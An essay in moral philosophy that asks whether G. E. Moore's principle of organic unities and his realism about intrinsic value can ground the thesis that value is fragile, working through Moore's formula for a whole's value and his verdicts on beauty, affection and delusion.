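# Organic unities and value holism as realist grounds for fragile value

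## The claim that value is fragile and its link to subjectivism

The fragility of value is the thesis that a future could keep almost everything people care about and still be worth next to nothing because it lacks one ingredient. Its best-known statement is the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher. Most of the discussion since has been among people who worry about what very capable AI systems would do. Defenders of the thesis usually argue that what is good depends on human psychology, which is an accident of evolution, so a future controlled by some other kind of mind would almost certainly lack what matters.

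The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore (1873–1958) offers a possible alternative foundation. Moore held that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, and that things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Someone who accepts both ideas might say that a good future needs all its ingredients together, without saying that human minds make it good. The question is whether that position holds up and how much of the fragility thesis it can support.

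### Intrinsic value, realism and subjectivism

A thing has intrinsic value when it is good for its own sake and not for its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this with a chain of reasons. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. If we keep asking why each thing is good, we eventually reach something for which the only answer is "it just is", and that thing has intrinsic value. Some philosophers call this final value and reserve "intrinsic" for value that depends only on a thing's internal properties. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) discusses this distinction. Here "intrinsic value" means value for its own sake.

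Being intrinsically good is also different from being good for somebody. A villain's health is good for the villain, but one can deny that it makes the world better. The fragility thesis concerns the value of the world, so it does not depend on whether the inhabitants of some bleak future are doing well by their own standards.

Realism about value is the view that some things are good or bad whether or not anyone desires or approves of them. For a realist, the pain of an animal on an island that nobody visits is bad, and it would still be bad if every human being came to approve of it. Moore was a realist of this kind. He rejected, among other definitions, the definition of a good thing as one we desire to desire. He objected that a person can always sensibly ask whether something we desire to desire is good, and that this question would make no sense if the definition were correct. The Stanford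 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree considerably about whether the argument works.

Realists can mention attitudes too, which causes some confusion. Thomas Hurka's overview *value theory* (2014) contrasts those who treat goodness as an unanalyzable property with those who define the good as whatever it is correct to love, or whatever people have moral reason to desire. Hurka thinks the two views are closer than they look, since the first group usually agrees that it is correct to love what is good. These are attitudes it is correct to have, and people may fail to have them.

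Subjectivism about value is the view that what is good depends on the attitudes of some person or group. A subjectivist might say that novelty is good because humans tire of repetition, and that it would have been worth nothing if they had evolved to be content with repetition. More careful versions appeal to the attitudes people would have after learning more and thinking longer.

### Three futures with one thing missing

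Yudkowsky's main claim is that the future will hold almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail. The system must also inherit what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use to revise their morals. He illustrates the claim with three imaginary minds.

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds a single highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time, throughout the space it can reach. Elsewhere he accepts repetition in breathing and the laws of physics at one extreme, and in lasting commitments such as thinking itself at the other. The novelty he has in mind lies between these extremes and requires learning something, so playing one level of a video game forever would not count as novel even if the pixels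 changed shade each time.

Another mind knows which feelings people most enjoy, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, when it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky compares it to an experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives a person any experiences they like while nothing outside matches them. The mind could even feel, falsely, that everything it met was wonderfully new.

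The last case reverses this. An optimizer has every human value except the value of subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries but no one is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he is unsure whether such a thing is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

From these cases he concludes that the future has more than one ingredient whose loss alone would reduce its value to nothing. He adds a limit that people often omit when they repeat the thesis: "Not every single blow will shatter all value". So he allows that losing some ingredients would be regrettable but no worse. He is also slightly inconsistent about whether the resulting future would be worth almost nothing or exactly nothing. He makes a more modest claim, which is easier to defend, in the post where he discusses breathing. There he puts sympathy alongside boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list and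 says only that losing one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, from the forum Yudkowsky founded, defines fragility differently, as the thesis that losing even a small part of the rules that make up human values could lead to results most people would now find unacceptable. It compares value to a telephone number, where getting nine of ten digits right does not reach someone 90 percent similar to your friend. The comparison conveys how sudden the loss could be, but it is stronger than Yudkowsky's version, since every digit matters equally and any wrong digit makes the call fail. It also gives no reason to think that value behaves like a telephone number. Many good things do not, and a meal without dessert, for example, can still have most of its value.

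*Value is Fragile* offers rather little on this point. Yudkowsky says that the full defence would run through three quarters of his earlier posts, and the objections he anticipates and answers in the essay all concern what other minds would want: that a superintelligence would not make such a gross mistake, that it would notice its goals were wrong and rewrite them, and that boredom is useful enough for any successful mind to have it. Someone who thinks that an eternity of one perfect experience would be a rather good outcome has raised none of these objections, and the essay offers that person only a description of the case.

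### Structure and supply

The thesis therefore contains two claims that need separate support. The structural claim is that a state of affairs lacking one particular ingredient is worth almost nothing, however much it has of the others. Such an ingredient is called essential, and a collapse is the loss of all or nearly all of a whole's value when an essential ingredient is removed. A graded loss, by contrast, leaves a substantial share of the value. The supply claim is that only a mind whose goals descend from human ones will put the essential ingredient into the future.

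Yudkowsky's case for the supply claim starts from evolution. Boredom helped our ancestors because it made them explore. Natural selection then left people with a desire for novelty as such, which they keep even where exploring brings no further benefit. A mind built differently could explore far more efficiently without any taste for novelty. It would search for as long as searching was useful, settle on the best option it had found, and repeat that option from then on. In general, Yudkowsky says, valuable things come about because some goal system values them and acts to create them. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will make paperclips, and no fact about the worth of novelty will prevent this.

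The headline claim needs both the supply claim and the structural claim, but a person can accept either one and reject the other. If no other kind of mind would ever care about novelty, but a future without it would still be nine tenths as good, then the supply claim is true and the structural claim is false. Losing human control over the future might then be a pity without being a catastrophe. If instead novelty is essential but many evolved species come to love it, the supply claim is false. Value could still collapse, but human beings would not be the only ones able to prevent it. Yudkowsky partly allows for this when he says that aliens who had independently evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness might make good friends.

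The structural claim has had less attention. One of the clearest statements of what it depends on is in a parenthesis in Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. Dai accepts that human values are complex and asks whether they must produce a complex future. Dai imagines an alien with all the usual human values plus an overriding wish to fill the universe with matter in a state of pure bliss. As long as the wish is out of reach, the alien is hard to tell from a person. If it passes its values to a superintelligent AI, the universe ends up very simple. Dai suggests that human beings may be a little like this, because most of their values need modest resources and only a few could go on absorbing whole galaxies. In that case, an AI with just those few values might deliver almost everything people want.

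Dai then notes that the argument assumes values are additive. If a value with modest needs multiplies the others, leaving it out could spoil the rest, so the AI would need that value as well. Whether a small omission does little harm or ruins the outcome therefore depends on how the values combine, not only on how many there are.

### Where subjectivism comes in

Near the end of *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that any change for the better requires a criterion of improvement, and that this criterion exists physically "in our brains, and our brains alone". Taken literally, the remark is only about where the criterion is, so a realist could accept it even though it sounds subjectivist. If only one mathematician knows a certain theorem, the theorem exists physically in one brain alone, but its truth does not depend on that brain. The remark does support the supply claim that if only human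 brains contain the criterion, only their descendants or copies will act on it.

Subjectivism matters more at an earlier stage, in explaining why value should have so many ingredients. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Dai's post, observed that many writers on the forum combine anti-realism with the view that value is complex, and he thought the two went well together. A realist who believes in a long list of separate goods seems to need a separate basic fact for each, and Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume more than one has to, counts against such a theory. If value depends on what human beings are like, a long list requires no extra assumptions, since evolution has already made human beings complicated. Ord saw a similar fit between realism and simple theories of value, such as the view that only pleasure is good.

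Ord described this combination without recommending it. He thought the forum was far too confident in its anti-realism, and cited a survey in which 56.3 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 27.7 percent anti-realism. Another commenter found that realism's lead was much narrower among specialists in the field, at 42.5 to 38.2 percent. Surveys cannot show that moral realism is true, but it has enough support among philosophers to make it worth asking whether value would still be fragile if it were.

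The label "subjectivist" does not fit Yudkowsky well. In *The Meaning of Right* he argues that "should", when a human uses it, stands for an enormous computation that includes whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else, along with the arguments that would change the speaker's mind. He compares this to arithmetic. It is a fact about seventeen objects that counting them off in fives leaves two over, even though no physical tag on them records it. On this account, murder would be just as wrong if a pill made everyone indifferent to it. The LessWrong Wiki calls the view cognitivist, meaning that moral statements have a definite subject matter and can be true, even if some minds have no interest in that subject matter.

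Attitudes still matter in this theory, because human psychology determines which computation the word "should" refers to. Creatures with other brains would have used a similar word for something else, and neither they nor we would be mistaken. Moore would disagree, because he held that goodness is a single property, so creatures who called paperclips good would be wrong. This dependence of value's content on human psychology is what matters for the claim that fragility rests on subjectivism, whatever the theory is called.

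### What a realist could accept

The structural claim describes how the worth of a state varies with what the state contains, not where value comes from, so realists can have views about it too. Yudkowsky's second and third cases suggest a reason to take it seriously. He says that feelings of discovery with no discoveries are worth almost nothing, and so are discoveries that nobody experiences. Together, the feelings and the discoveries make a good future. Two amounts close to zero don't add up to a large one, so if all three judgments are right, the value of the combination must come from something other than the separate values of its parts. Moore's principle allows for this, and he did not think the combination needed anyone's approval to be good.

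Ord's point about simplicity is less of an obstacle here than it might seem. The LessWrong Wiki presents fragility alongside complexity, the claim that no short set of rules could capture what people value, but a simple theory can also make value fragile. Suppose the only good thing in the universe were conscious contact with reality. That theory takes a few words to state, yet it implies that a world without consciousness, or without contact with reality, would have nothing good in it. To explain why value would collapse without one ingredient, a realist needs a small number of essential ingredients and a rule for combining them. This is much less than the long list of human values that Ord thought a realist would struggle to justify.

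The supply claim is harder for a realist to adopt, because if goodness is there to be found, minds with no human ancestry might find it. The structural claim leaves open whether they would.

### A missing ingredient and a small error

People often use "fragility" for something else, the effect of getting a value slightly wrong rather than leaving it out. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that many readers take from Yudkowsky the lesson that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values tends to produce worthless places. Carlsmith repeats the researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's three cases are rather special ways of being slightly wrong, since each removes one whole dimension of value. But Yudkowsky sometimes makes the broader claim. He has written that if someone had an exact thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and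 began to alter it, the value an AI produced from it would fall off rapidly.

The best formal argument Carlsmith knows of for the broader claim comes from work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Over the familiar range of options, a true standard of value and a slightly wrong copy mostly agree, so choosing by the copy does little harm. But a very powerful optimizer searches a vastly larger range, and somewhere in that range the two stop agreeing. There, the highest possible score on the copy is no evidence of true value, and the best guess is that the outcome is worth as much as a random arrangement of matter, which is presumably very little. Carlsmith does not think this argument is airtight, and says its supporters need to explain much more fully when and why the two standards would stop agreeing.

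The argument about small errors does not require a whole to differ in value from the sum of its parts. It requires an enormous space of mostly worthless options and a guide that becomes unreliable far out in that space. The argument about a missing ingredient does not require an optimizer. On Yudkowsky's view, a civilization that drifted into replaying one experience for thousands of years would be as empty as one that a machine had designed that way. Moore's principle concerns how the parts of a good thing combine, so it bears on the missing ingredient but has little bearing on the small error.

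Some people do not find the futures in question empty. Carlsmith reports that various friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experiences, or with life in an experience machine, and that a few are much less excited than Yudkowsky about tying moral importance to consciousness. A subjectivist can say that these people and Yudkowsky have different values, and that the same future is precious relative to one set of values and worthless relative to the other. A realist has to say that somebody is mistaken and give some reason to think it is the friends.

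## Moore's principle of organic unities

A realist who thinks that an eternity of one repeated experience would be nearly worthless has to explain how losing a single ingredient can remove so much value. Moore set out an idea that might explain this in *Principia Ethica* (1903), near the end of the first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*. He observes that something good, bad or indifferent by itself can also be part of a larger whole, which may also have intrinsic value. In an italicised sentence, he warns against taking for granted that a whole is worth exactly what its parts are worth when added together.

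Philosophers disagree about how new Moore's principle was. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, says earlier ethics had mostly missed the subject, though he points to Franz Brentano's work. Thomas Baldwin, whose view appears in *Moore in the Middle* (2003), thinks the British Idealist F. H. Bradley had already stated the principle.

Moore goes through the possible combinations and says how sure he is of each.

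| Parts | What the whole may be worth | How sure Moore is |
|---|---|---|
| Two good things | Immensely more than their sum | Certain |
| A good thing and an indifferent thing | Immensely more than the good thing | Certain |
| Two bad things, or a bad thing and an indifferent one | Much worse than the sum of their badness | Certain |
| Indifferent things only | A great deal, for good or ill | It seems so |
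| A good whole with a bad thing added | More than the good whole alone | Doubtful, but possible |
| A bad thing added to another bad thing | Something positively good | Doubtful, but possible |

Moore returned to pairs of evils in the book's last chapter, *The Ideal*, and saw no reason to think that two great evils by themselves ever make something good overall. The combination that matters for the fragility thesis is a good thing with an indifferent one. An indifferent thing has no value by itself, so on an additive theory we could leave it out of the future without losing any value. If Moore is right, leaving it out could remove almost all of the future's value.

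### The beautiful object

Moore uses the example of a beautiful object. He thinks that being conscious of it has great intrinsic value, but that the object has comparatively little if nobody is aware of it. Most people would say it then has none. Being conscious of the object is a whole with two parts, the object and the consciousness. Someone who thinks a whole's value is the sum of its parts' values will therefore conclude that the rest of the value belongs to the consciousness.

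Moore replies that consciousness is present whenever anyone is aware of anything, and that some of those states are worth very little. Suppose that seeing a fine painting is worth 100 and the unseen painting is worth 1. If the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, consciousness is worth 99. But a person staring at a blank wall is conscious too, so staring at the wall should also be worth about 99, and hardly anyone would say that it is. The wall is close to neutral, so it can't be bad enough to cancel 99 units of good. Most of the 100 must then belong to the painting and consciousness together rather than to either one alone.

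The argument works only if consciousness itself has the same value whether its object is the wall or the painting. If its value rose with the beauty of its object, a philosopher could still hold that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, but Moore's conception of intrinsic value rules out such variation. He also says that the example shows what he means by an organic whole even if he has misjudged this case.

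"Being conscious" is an odd sort of part, because we can't remove it from someone's seeing a painting as we can take a wheel off a car. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, complains that talk of parts makes little sense until we know what kind of thing has them, and notes that Moore ascribed value at different times to objects, to their existence, to types of object and to their states. Zimmerman settles on particular states, such as John's being pleased at Mary's pain at a certain time. The less specific state of John's being pleased counts as part of this one because he is pleased in virtue of being pleased at her pain. The fragility thesis needs some such account because novelty is a feature of how experiences follow one another, and could not be part of a future in the way a wheel is part of a car.

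### The formula

In *The Ideal*, Moore notices that "the value of a thing as a whole" can mean two quantities. One arises solely from the combination, and he calls it the value as a whole. The other is the total, the value on the whole. They are related like this:

value on the whole = value as a whole + the sum of the values of the parts

Suppose a whole is worth 100 and its two parts are worth 1 and 2. The parts contribute 3, so its value as a whole is 97. If we remove the part worth 1, we also lose the 97, since the combination no longer exists. What remains is worth 2, so the loss is 98. On an additive theory, removing a part reduces the total value by exactly that part's value, here 1.

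If we remove the part worth 2 instead, the loss is 99. The two losses add up to 197, nearly twice the value of the whole, because each removal destroys the same 97. So we cannot measure a part's share of a whole's value by how much we would lose without it.

How much value is lost when a part is removed depends on how much of the total comes from the combination of parts. Moore remarks that where the parts have little or no value, the value as a whole is "nearly or absolutely identical" with the value of the entire thing. But if a whole worth 100 has parts worth 45 and 50, its value as a whole is only 5, and removing the part worth 45 leaves half the original value. This whole is organic, but its value declines by degrees rather than collapsing.

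The value as a whole can be negative. In Zimmerman's example of malicious pleasure, John's being pleased at Mary's pain is worth −10 on the whole, his simply being pleased is worth +5, and nothing else in the state has any value. The value as a whole must then be −15.

The combination can also have positive value when every part is bad. Moore's example is the punishment of a wicked person. If the wickedness is worth −10, the pain of the punishment −4 and the combination +6, the total is −8, which is still bad but better than the −10 of wickedness without punishment. Moore concludes that where one evil already exists, it may be worth creating another, apart from any good effects. Those who reject retribution will reject the +6, but the arithmetic shows that, on Moore's theory, removing something bad from the world can make the world worse.

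Moore describes a thing's value "as a whole" as the difference between the worth of the entire thing and the summed worth of its parts. This formula does not by itself explain where value comes from, because any set of values will yield such a difference, even if it is zero. The controversial claims are that the difference is sometimes large and that the parts have fixed values to subtract.

### A part is not a means

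A good thing may depend on something that has no value in itself. *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* distinguishes two ways this can happen. The valueless thing may be a means, which is necessary only because of the laws of nature. A painter needs brushes, but under different laws the same painting might exist without them, and destroying the brushes afterwards takes nothing from the painting. The valueless thing may instead be a part of the good whole, in which case it is necessary whatever the laws of nature are, because we cannot conceive of that whole without it.

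The distinction affects what a future could do without. If variety is good only as a means of preventing boredom, a drug that prevented boredom would work just as well, but no invention could replace variety if it is part of what makes a life good.

Moore thinks a part can be necessary to a valuable whole without being valuable itself. To infer otherwise, he argues, is like reasoning that because there are two stones, each of the stones is two. In his view a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it. If it has no value alone, it has none in the whole, and to say that it has value "as a part" is only to say that it belongs to something that has value. The part's existence may still be far more desirable in one setting than in another, because in one of them it helps to make up something better.

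Someone who accepts Moore's principle can think that a future without novelty would be dreadful even if they don't think novelty is valuable in itself. Novelty on its own may be worthless, as is plausible for random noise, but that would not show that a good future could do without it.

### What "organic" leaves out

Moore adopted the word "organic" somewhat reluctantly, because philosophers influenced by Hegel were using it to mean several things. He used it only to mean that a whole's intrinsic value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

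Moore excludes causal interdependence from his definition of an organic unity. Many parts of a living body depend on one another to keep existing, but they need not have any value in themselves. In a picture, by contrast, one patch of colour does not keep another in existence, yet the picture may be ruined without it. So if the institutions of some future society all depended on one another, we could infer how easily the society could break down, but not whether its goodness was organic.

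Moore also rejects the Hegelian doctrine that a part would not be what it is outside its whole, or has no meaning apart from it. He thinks the doctrine contradicts itself, because to say that an arm is part of a body, we must be able to think of the arm as distinct from the body. The doctrine is tempting because a severed arm differs from a living one. Moore answers that the dead arm as such was never part of the body. Whatever the two arms have in common is exactly the same in both, and the living arm's other properties are gone. People also confuse "it has no meaning apart from the body" with "it has no importance apart from the body". The second claim may be true, but it doesn't imply that the arm is a different thing when attached.

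According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Idealists such as Bradley accepted that a whole can differ in value from its parts, but thought that the parts lose their identities and values in the whole. If so, the value of the whole cannot be calculated from the values of its parts. Moore held that the parts and their values remain intact in the whole, so their values can still be added.

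### Value and a thing's own nature

Nothing so far requires realism, since a subjectivist could accept the formula and say that human attitudes determine all the numbers in it. Moore (1922) explains in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* why he rejects that view of value. He calls a kind of value intrinsic when whether a thing has it, and how much, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". A thing must therefore have the same intrinsic value in all circumstances, as must anything exactly like it.

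Moore means the "must" to be unconditional. His claim is stronger than saying that exactly similar things are always equally good, or that a law of nature makes them so. He compares goodness with colour, since any patch exactly like a certain yellow patch would be yellow even in a universe with different causal laws.

Subjective properties fail this test. If a sunset is good because it pleases me, an exactly similar sunset in a universe without me would not be good. Saying that it would please anyone who saw it does not help, because in a universe with other causal laws it might please nobody. Some theories that don't mention feelings fail too. Suppose "better" means "better fitted to survive". Whether one type of creature is fitter than another is an objective matter, but it depends on the environment, so the same type could be better in one place and worse in another. Moore thinks people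 who insist that goodness is objective would dislike this theory as much as any subjectivist one, and that they really mean that goodness is intrinsic.

Moore's argument is less effective against Yudkowsky's view, because people can apply the standard that human psychology picks out even to universes without humans. If they judge a thing by this standard only on its own nature, they will always reach the same verdict on exactly similar things. To exclude Yudkowsky's view, Moore has to fall back on his claim that goodness is a single property.

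Moore's best-known example of value that doesn't depend on anyone experiencing it is in the chapter *Hedonism*. He asks the reader to imagine a world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and another that is one heap of filth, and to suppose that no human being could ever see either. He thinks it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist than the filthy one. A subjectivist can answer that the reader is judging both worlds by tastes formed in the actual world. Moore later gave up the example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1912 he took all intrinsic goods to involve some state of consciousness.

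That change did not make him a subjectivist, because the view that every good state includes a mind does not imply that any mind's approval makes the state good.

Moore's strict account of intrinsic value also explains the form of his principle. If a part's value depends only on the part's own nature, then putting it into a whole cannot change that value, and any extra value must belong to the whole. Other realists have been less strict. A. C. Ewing, for example, argued that a thing's intrinsic value can depend on some of its relations to other things. So a realist need not accept Moore's version of the principle, and philosophers still dispute whether a part's value can change when it joins a whole.

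### Judging things in isolation

Moore determines what has intrinsic value, and how much, by asking what we would judge good if it existed "in absolute isolation". He gives two reasons for this method in *The Ideal*. It stops us from mistaking useful things for good ones, since a world containing only useful things would plainly be worthless. It also stops us from concluding that, if one part of a whole has no value, the whole's value must lie entirely in the other parts.

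In *Hedonism*, Moore accuses the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick of the second mistake. Sidgwick had argued that only happiness is desirable for its own sake, and that contemplating beauty is not, once we set aside the happiness it brings. Moore replies that Sidgwick considered the contemplation without the happiness but forgot to consider the happiness by itself. Moore is sure that it would not be a very good thing if only consciousness of pleasure existed, however much of it there was. The value may belong to the enjoyment of beauty as a whole, with little or none in either part. Moore's imagined universe of pure pleasure is similar to the futures that Yudkowsky describes, and his verdict on it also depends on readers considering the case and agreeing.

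Used properly, the method gives us the numbers for the formula. We judge the whole by itself, then each part by itself, and subtract the values of the parts from the value of the whole. But taken literally, the method is impossible to carry out, because John's being pleased at noon cannot exist without John and noon. The philosopher Noah Lemos, who defends organic unities in *Intrinsic Value*, calls Moore's version "ontological isolationism" and proposes "intentional isolationism" instead. Zimmerman agrees with him. On Lemos's version, we isolate the state only in thought. We consider John's being pleased under just that description, and keep its causes, effects and surroundings out of mind so that they don't affect our judgment.

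The repair makes the method usable but not easy. A person who pictures one experience replayed forever may imagine getting tired of it and value it less for that reason, even though the imagined mind never tires. Also, if Moore is wrong that parts keep their value, a thing's value in isolation is a poor guide to its value anywhere else, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* points out.

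### Between the principle and a collapse

In his italicised sentence, Moore rejects the assumption that a whole's value equals the sum of its parts' values, but he gives no general rule to replace it. He is certain that some wholes are organic, but it doesn't follow that a particular whole is, let alone a whole future, so each has to be judged separately. An organic whole's value may also differ only slightly from the sum. If parts worth 1 and 2 make a whole worth 3.1, the whole is organic by Moore's definition, but removing the part worth 1 still leaves almost two thirds of the value.

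Moore also says that a good cannot exist without its parts, because once a part is gone, what remains is not the thing to which we ascribed the value. This is true of every whole, including mere sums, so it does not imply that losing one part destroys the value of the rest. If someone takes one coin from a pile of a hundred, that pile of a hundred no longer exists, but the other ninety-nine coins can still be spent.

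In the example with parts worth 1 and 2, the remaining value was easy to state because only one part was left. If we add a third part worth 3, and the three together are worth 100, then removing the part worth 1 leaves two parts that are still related to each other and may form a smaller whole with its own value. Moore's principle is consistent with that whole being worth 5 or 95.

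## Which ingredients Moore thought a good state needs

Moore's principle allows almost any amount of value to remain when a good thing loses a part, so we can learn only from particular cases whether the loss makes its value collapse. Moore works through a series of these cases in *The Ideal*. He thinks the enjoyment of beautiful objects and affection between people are by far the most valuable things we know. Both are states of mind with several parts.

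Moore thought the enjoyment of beauty, at its best, includes an emotion, an awareness of the object's beautiful qualities, and a true belief that the object exists. Affection for a person needs all three, and the person must also be good. He judges the value of what is left when one of these is missing.

| What is missing | What remains | What Moore thinks it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| The emotion | Seeing the beautiful qualities and feeling nothing | Little or nothing |
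| Awareness of the beautiful qualities | The feeling, with nothing in mind for it to be about | Little or nothing |
| Beauty in the qualities admired | Admiration of something ugly | Nothing beyond what the emotion is worth alone, and usually a considerable evil |
| Belief that the object exists | Imagination | A great good |
| The truth of that belief | Delusion | A great good, though less than imagination |
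| Goodness in the person loved | Affection for qualities that do not deserve it | Possibly nothing, possibly a great evil |

According to these verdicts, a good state loses nearly all its value without its emotion or its awareness, but loses value only by degree when it does not match reality.

### Emotion and awareness

A man might look at a fine picture, see the qualities that make it beautiful and know that they are beautiful, but feel nothing. Moore does not give this state of mind the highest praise, because the man does not appreciate what he sees. The viewer's emotion also has to suit the object, since different kinds of beauty call for different feelings. A suitable emotion, for Moore, is the one that makes the best whole when someone feels it towards that kind of beauty.

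The awareness has to include the qualities that make the object beautiful. Moore gives the example of a man who looks at a beautiful picture and sees many of its qualities, but not those. He also asks what the emotion excited by Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would be worth without any consciousness of the notes or the relations between them. He then imagines a listener who hears every note and has the emotion, but misses the melodic and harmonic relations that make up even the smallest beautiful element of the piece. He thinks both symphony cases lack something necessary.

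Moore concludes that the emotion and the awareness each have little or no value without the other. He makes a better case for this about the emotion. A surge of triumph with no music in mind is rather like the effect of a drug, and few people would call it a great good. For the awareness, he starts from the milder claim that the unmoved viewer does not deserve the highest praise, and then says it is obvious that awareness alone is worth little. But someone who follows every change of key without being stirred still understands something difficult, and anyone who thinks understanding is good in itself will expect a fair amount of value to remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Moore in 1903 gave knowledge little or no value of its own, unlike many philosophers who otherwise shared his outlook. His claim that little or no value remains without the emotion therefore depends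 on a judgement that other realists reject.

### Admiring something ugly

Moore distinguishes two ways of seeing beauty where there is none. Someone makes an error of judgement when they credit an object with beautiful qualities it does not have, and an error of taste when they admire qualities that are in fact ugly.

An error of taste leaves only whatever value the emotion has alone, and Moore thinks the error is a considerable evil in most cases, if not all. The loss can therefore exceed the entire value of the original state. If an ugly object replaces the beautiful one a person admires, and the admiration stays the same, a great good may become an evil.

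Moore means this in a realist sense. He defines a beautiful thing as one whose admiring contemplation is good in itself, and says that its beauty does not depend on how particular people would feel about it. So a population that adored ugly things would get nothing good from doing so, even if everyone sincerely adored them.

The definition also weakens the example as evidence. If "beautiful" means "such that admiring it is good", then anyone who calls a thing ugly has already denied that admiring it is good, and the verdict that such admiration has no positive value adds nothing. The definition doesn't settle whether such admiration is often bad, or which things are ugly. On the second question, Moore thinks that anything a considerable number of people find beautiful probably has some beautiful quality, and that people who disagree are mostly attending to different qualities of the same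 object.

### Imagination and false belief

An error of judgement does much less damage. The person is aware of qualities that really are beautiful and feels the right emotion towards them, and is wrong only in believing that something has them. Moore compares this person with two others. One has the same awareness and emotion, and a true belief. The other merely imagines the object, as readers of a novel do, without believing or disbelieving in it. He thinks all three states include great positive goods. In the summary that closes *The Ideal*, he repeats that these are undoubtedly goods even when the thing or person loved is imaginary.

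Moore thinks a state is much better if it includes a true belief that its object exists than if the object is only imagined, and worse if that belief is false. In pure imagination, whether the object exists makes no difference to the state's value. He thinks the world would improve if we could replace the best landscape paintings with real scenes of equal beauty. He also says that people with a strong respect for truth would rate a poet's contemplation of the Kingdom of Heaven above a believer's if no such Kingdom exists.

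Moore tries to exclude other considerations that could produce the same ranking. True beliefs are useful, because people act on what they believe and mistakes lead to disappointment or worse. An object that exists may also be good in itself, particularly if it is a person. Moore thinks true belief adds value beyond its usefulness and the value of its object.

True belief is worth as little by itself as the emotion or the awareness, and joining it to only one of them produces nothing of great value. The emotion and the awareness together are a great good even without it. Suppose those two together are worth 40, all three are worth 100, and any one alone or any other pair is worth about 1. If we take away the true belief, 40 remains, or rather less if a false belief replaces it. If we take away the emotion, about 1 remains, even though the person still sees the beautiful qualities and rightly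 believes in them.

Moore calls knowledge "an absolutely essential constituent in the highest goods". He means that the highest goods all contain knowledge, not that their value collapses without it. What remains without knowledge is still a great good, so knowledge is not the kind of essential ingredient that the fragility thesis requires.

Moore even thinks true belief can make up for weaker emotion and a less beautiful object. Enjoying a modest landscape that exists may be as good as enjoying a magnificent imaginary one, or better. Likewise, if God does not exist, love of God may be inferior to love of a human being, although God would be the more perfect object. Presumably enough beauty could also make up for the object not being real, but Moore does not suggest that any amount could make up for feeling nothing.

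### Affection for people

Moore treats personal affection as the appreciation of someone's qualities, above all their qualities of mind, which must be good as well as beautiful. If the emotion does not fit what the person feeling it is aware of, the state can lose all its value or become a great evil. He accepts that much human company may have little or no value, or be positively bad. He does not say how much value remains when the person loved is merely ordinary.

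Losing some ingredients reduces a state's value less than losing others. Moore thinks that in every actual case of valuable affection, we love the looks, words and actions that express a person's character along with the character itself. He thinks love of mental qualities alone would be worth less, and he finds such love very difficult to imagine.

Affection also depends indirectly on the enjoyment of beauty. Moore thinks a mind is admirable largely for its emotional contemplation of beautiful things, so admiring a mind partly means admiring that contemplation. He ranks the love of love far above the mere love of beauty, but only if the first includes the second. If nobody could appreciate beauty any longer, affection would therefore lose some of its value too, because friends would have less to admire in each other.

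The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes this as a curiously restricted picture of love. Moore's lover admires the other person but does nothing for or with them, and the admired qualities do not include happiness, knowledge or achievement. On a fuller account, love would depend less on beauty, because a friend who had lost all sense of beauty would still have much worth caring about.

### A universe with one deluded person

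To test whether truth matters apart from its usefulness, Moore imagines a person who spends eternity contemplating the most beautiful scenery and keeping company with the most admirable people imaginable. All of it is an illusion that never breaks down, and the universe contains nothing but this person. Moore judges this universe "greatly inferior in value" to one in which everything the person believes in exists just as he believes it does.

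Any theory that counts admirable people as good can easily explain part of the gap, since the second universe contains more of them. Moore claims that the falsity of the belief also accounts for some of it. He asks us to consider someone who imagines the beautiful objects without believing in them, when they do in fact exist. This case includes all the value of the objects' existence, yet Moore thinks it is much less good than one in which the person also believes in them. The extra value must come from believing in the objects when they are real, so the deluded person lacks this value as well as the value of the objects' existence.

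Moore adds a case of mistaken identity. Someone loves a person, and a worthy person exists, but the qualities loved are exactly like the qualities that exist without being the same ones. Both people exist and are admirable, but Moore still finds this less satisfactory than a case in which the person loved is the one who exists.

"Greatly inferior" is a comparison, so it does not specify how much value the deluded person's universe has. Moore never calls it worthless, and he could hardly have done so, because this person has the awareness and emotion that Moore counts as a great positive good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the value of such contemplation, apart from its object's existence, as moderate. In a similar case nearer to ordinary life, Moore says only that most people would, on reflection, hesitate to prefer the happiness of a madman who is convinced that the world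 is ideal to their own enjoyment of lesser goods that exist, not that they would find the madman's happiness empty.

*Value is Fragile* describes a mind that feels it has made discoveries, found the perfect lover and helped a friend. This mind seems to be in much the same position as Moore's deluded person, but Yudkowsky's verdict is harsher than Moore's. He calls this future dull because it is repetitive and the mind only feels as if its experiences were new. The example therefore removes real novelty as well as real objects, and the verdict may be due as much to the repetition as to the illusion. Moore does not say whether the scenery his deluded person sees ever changes.

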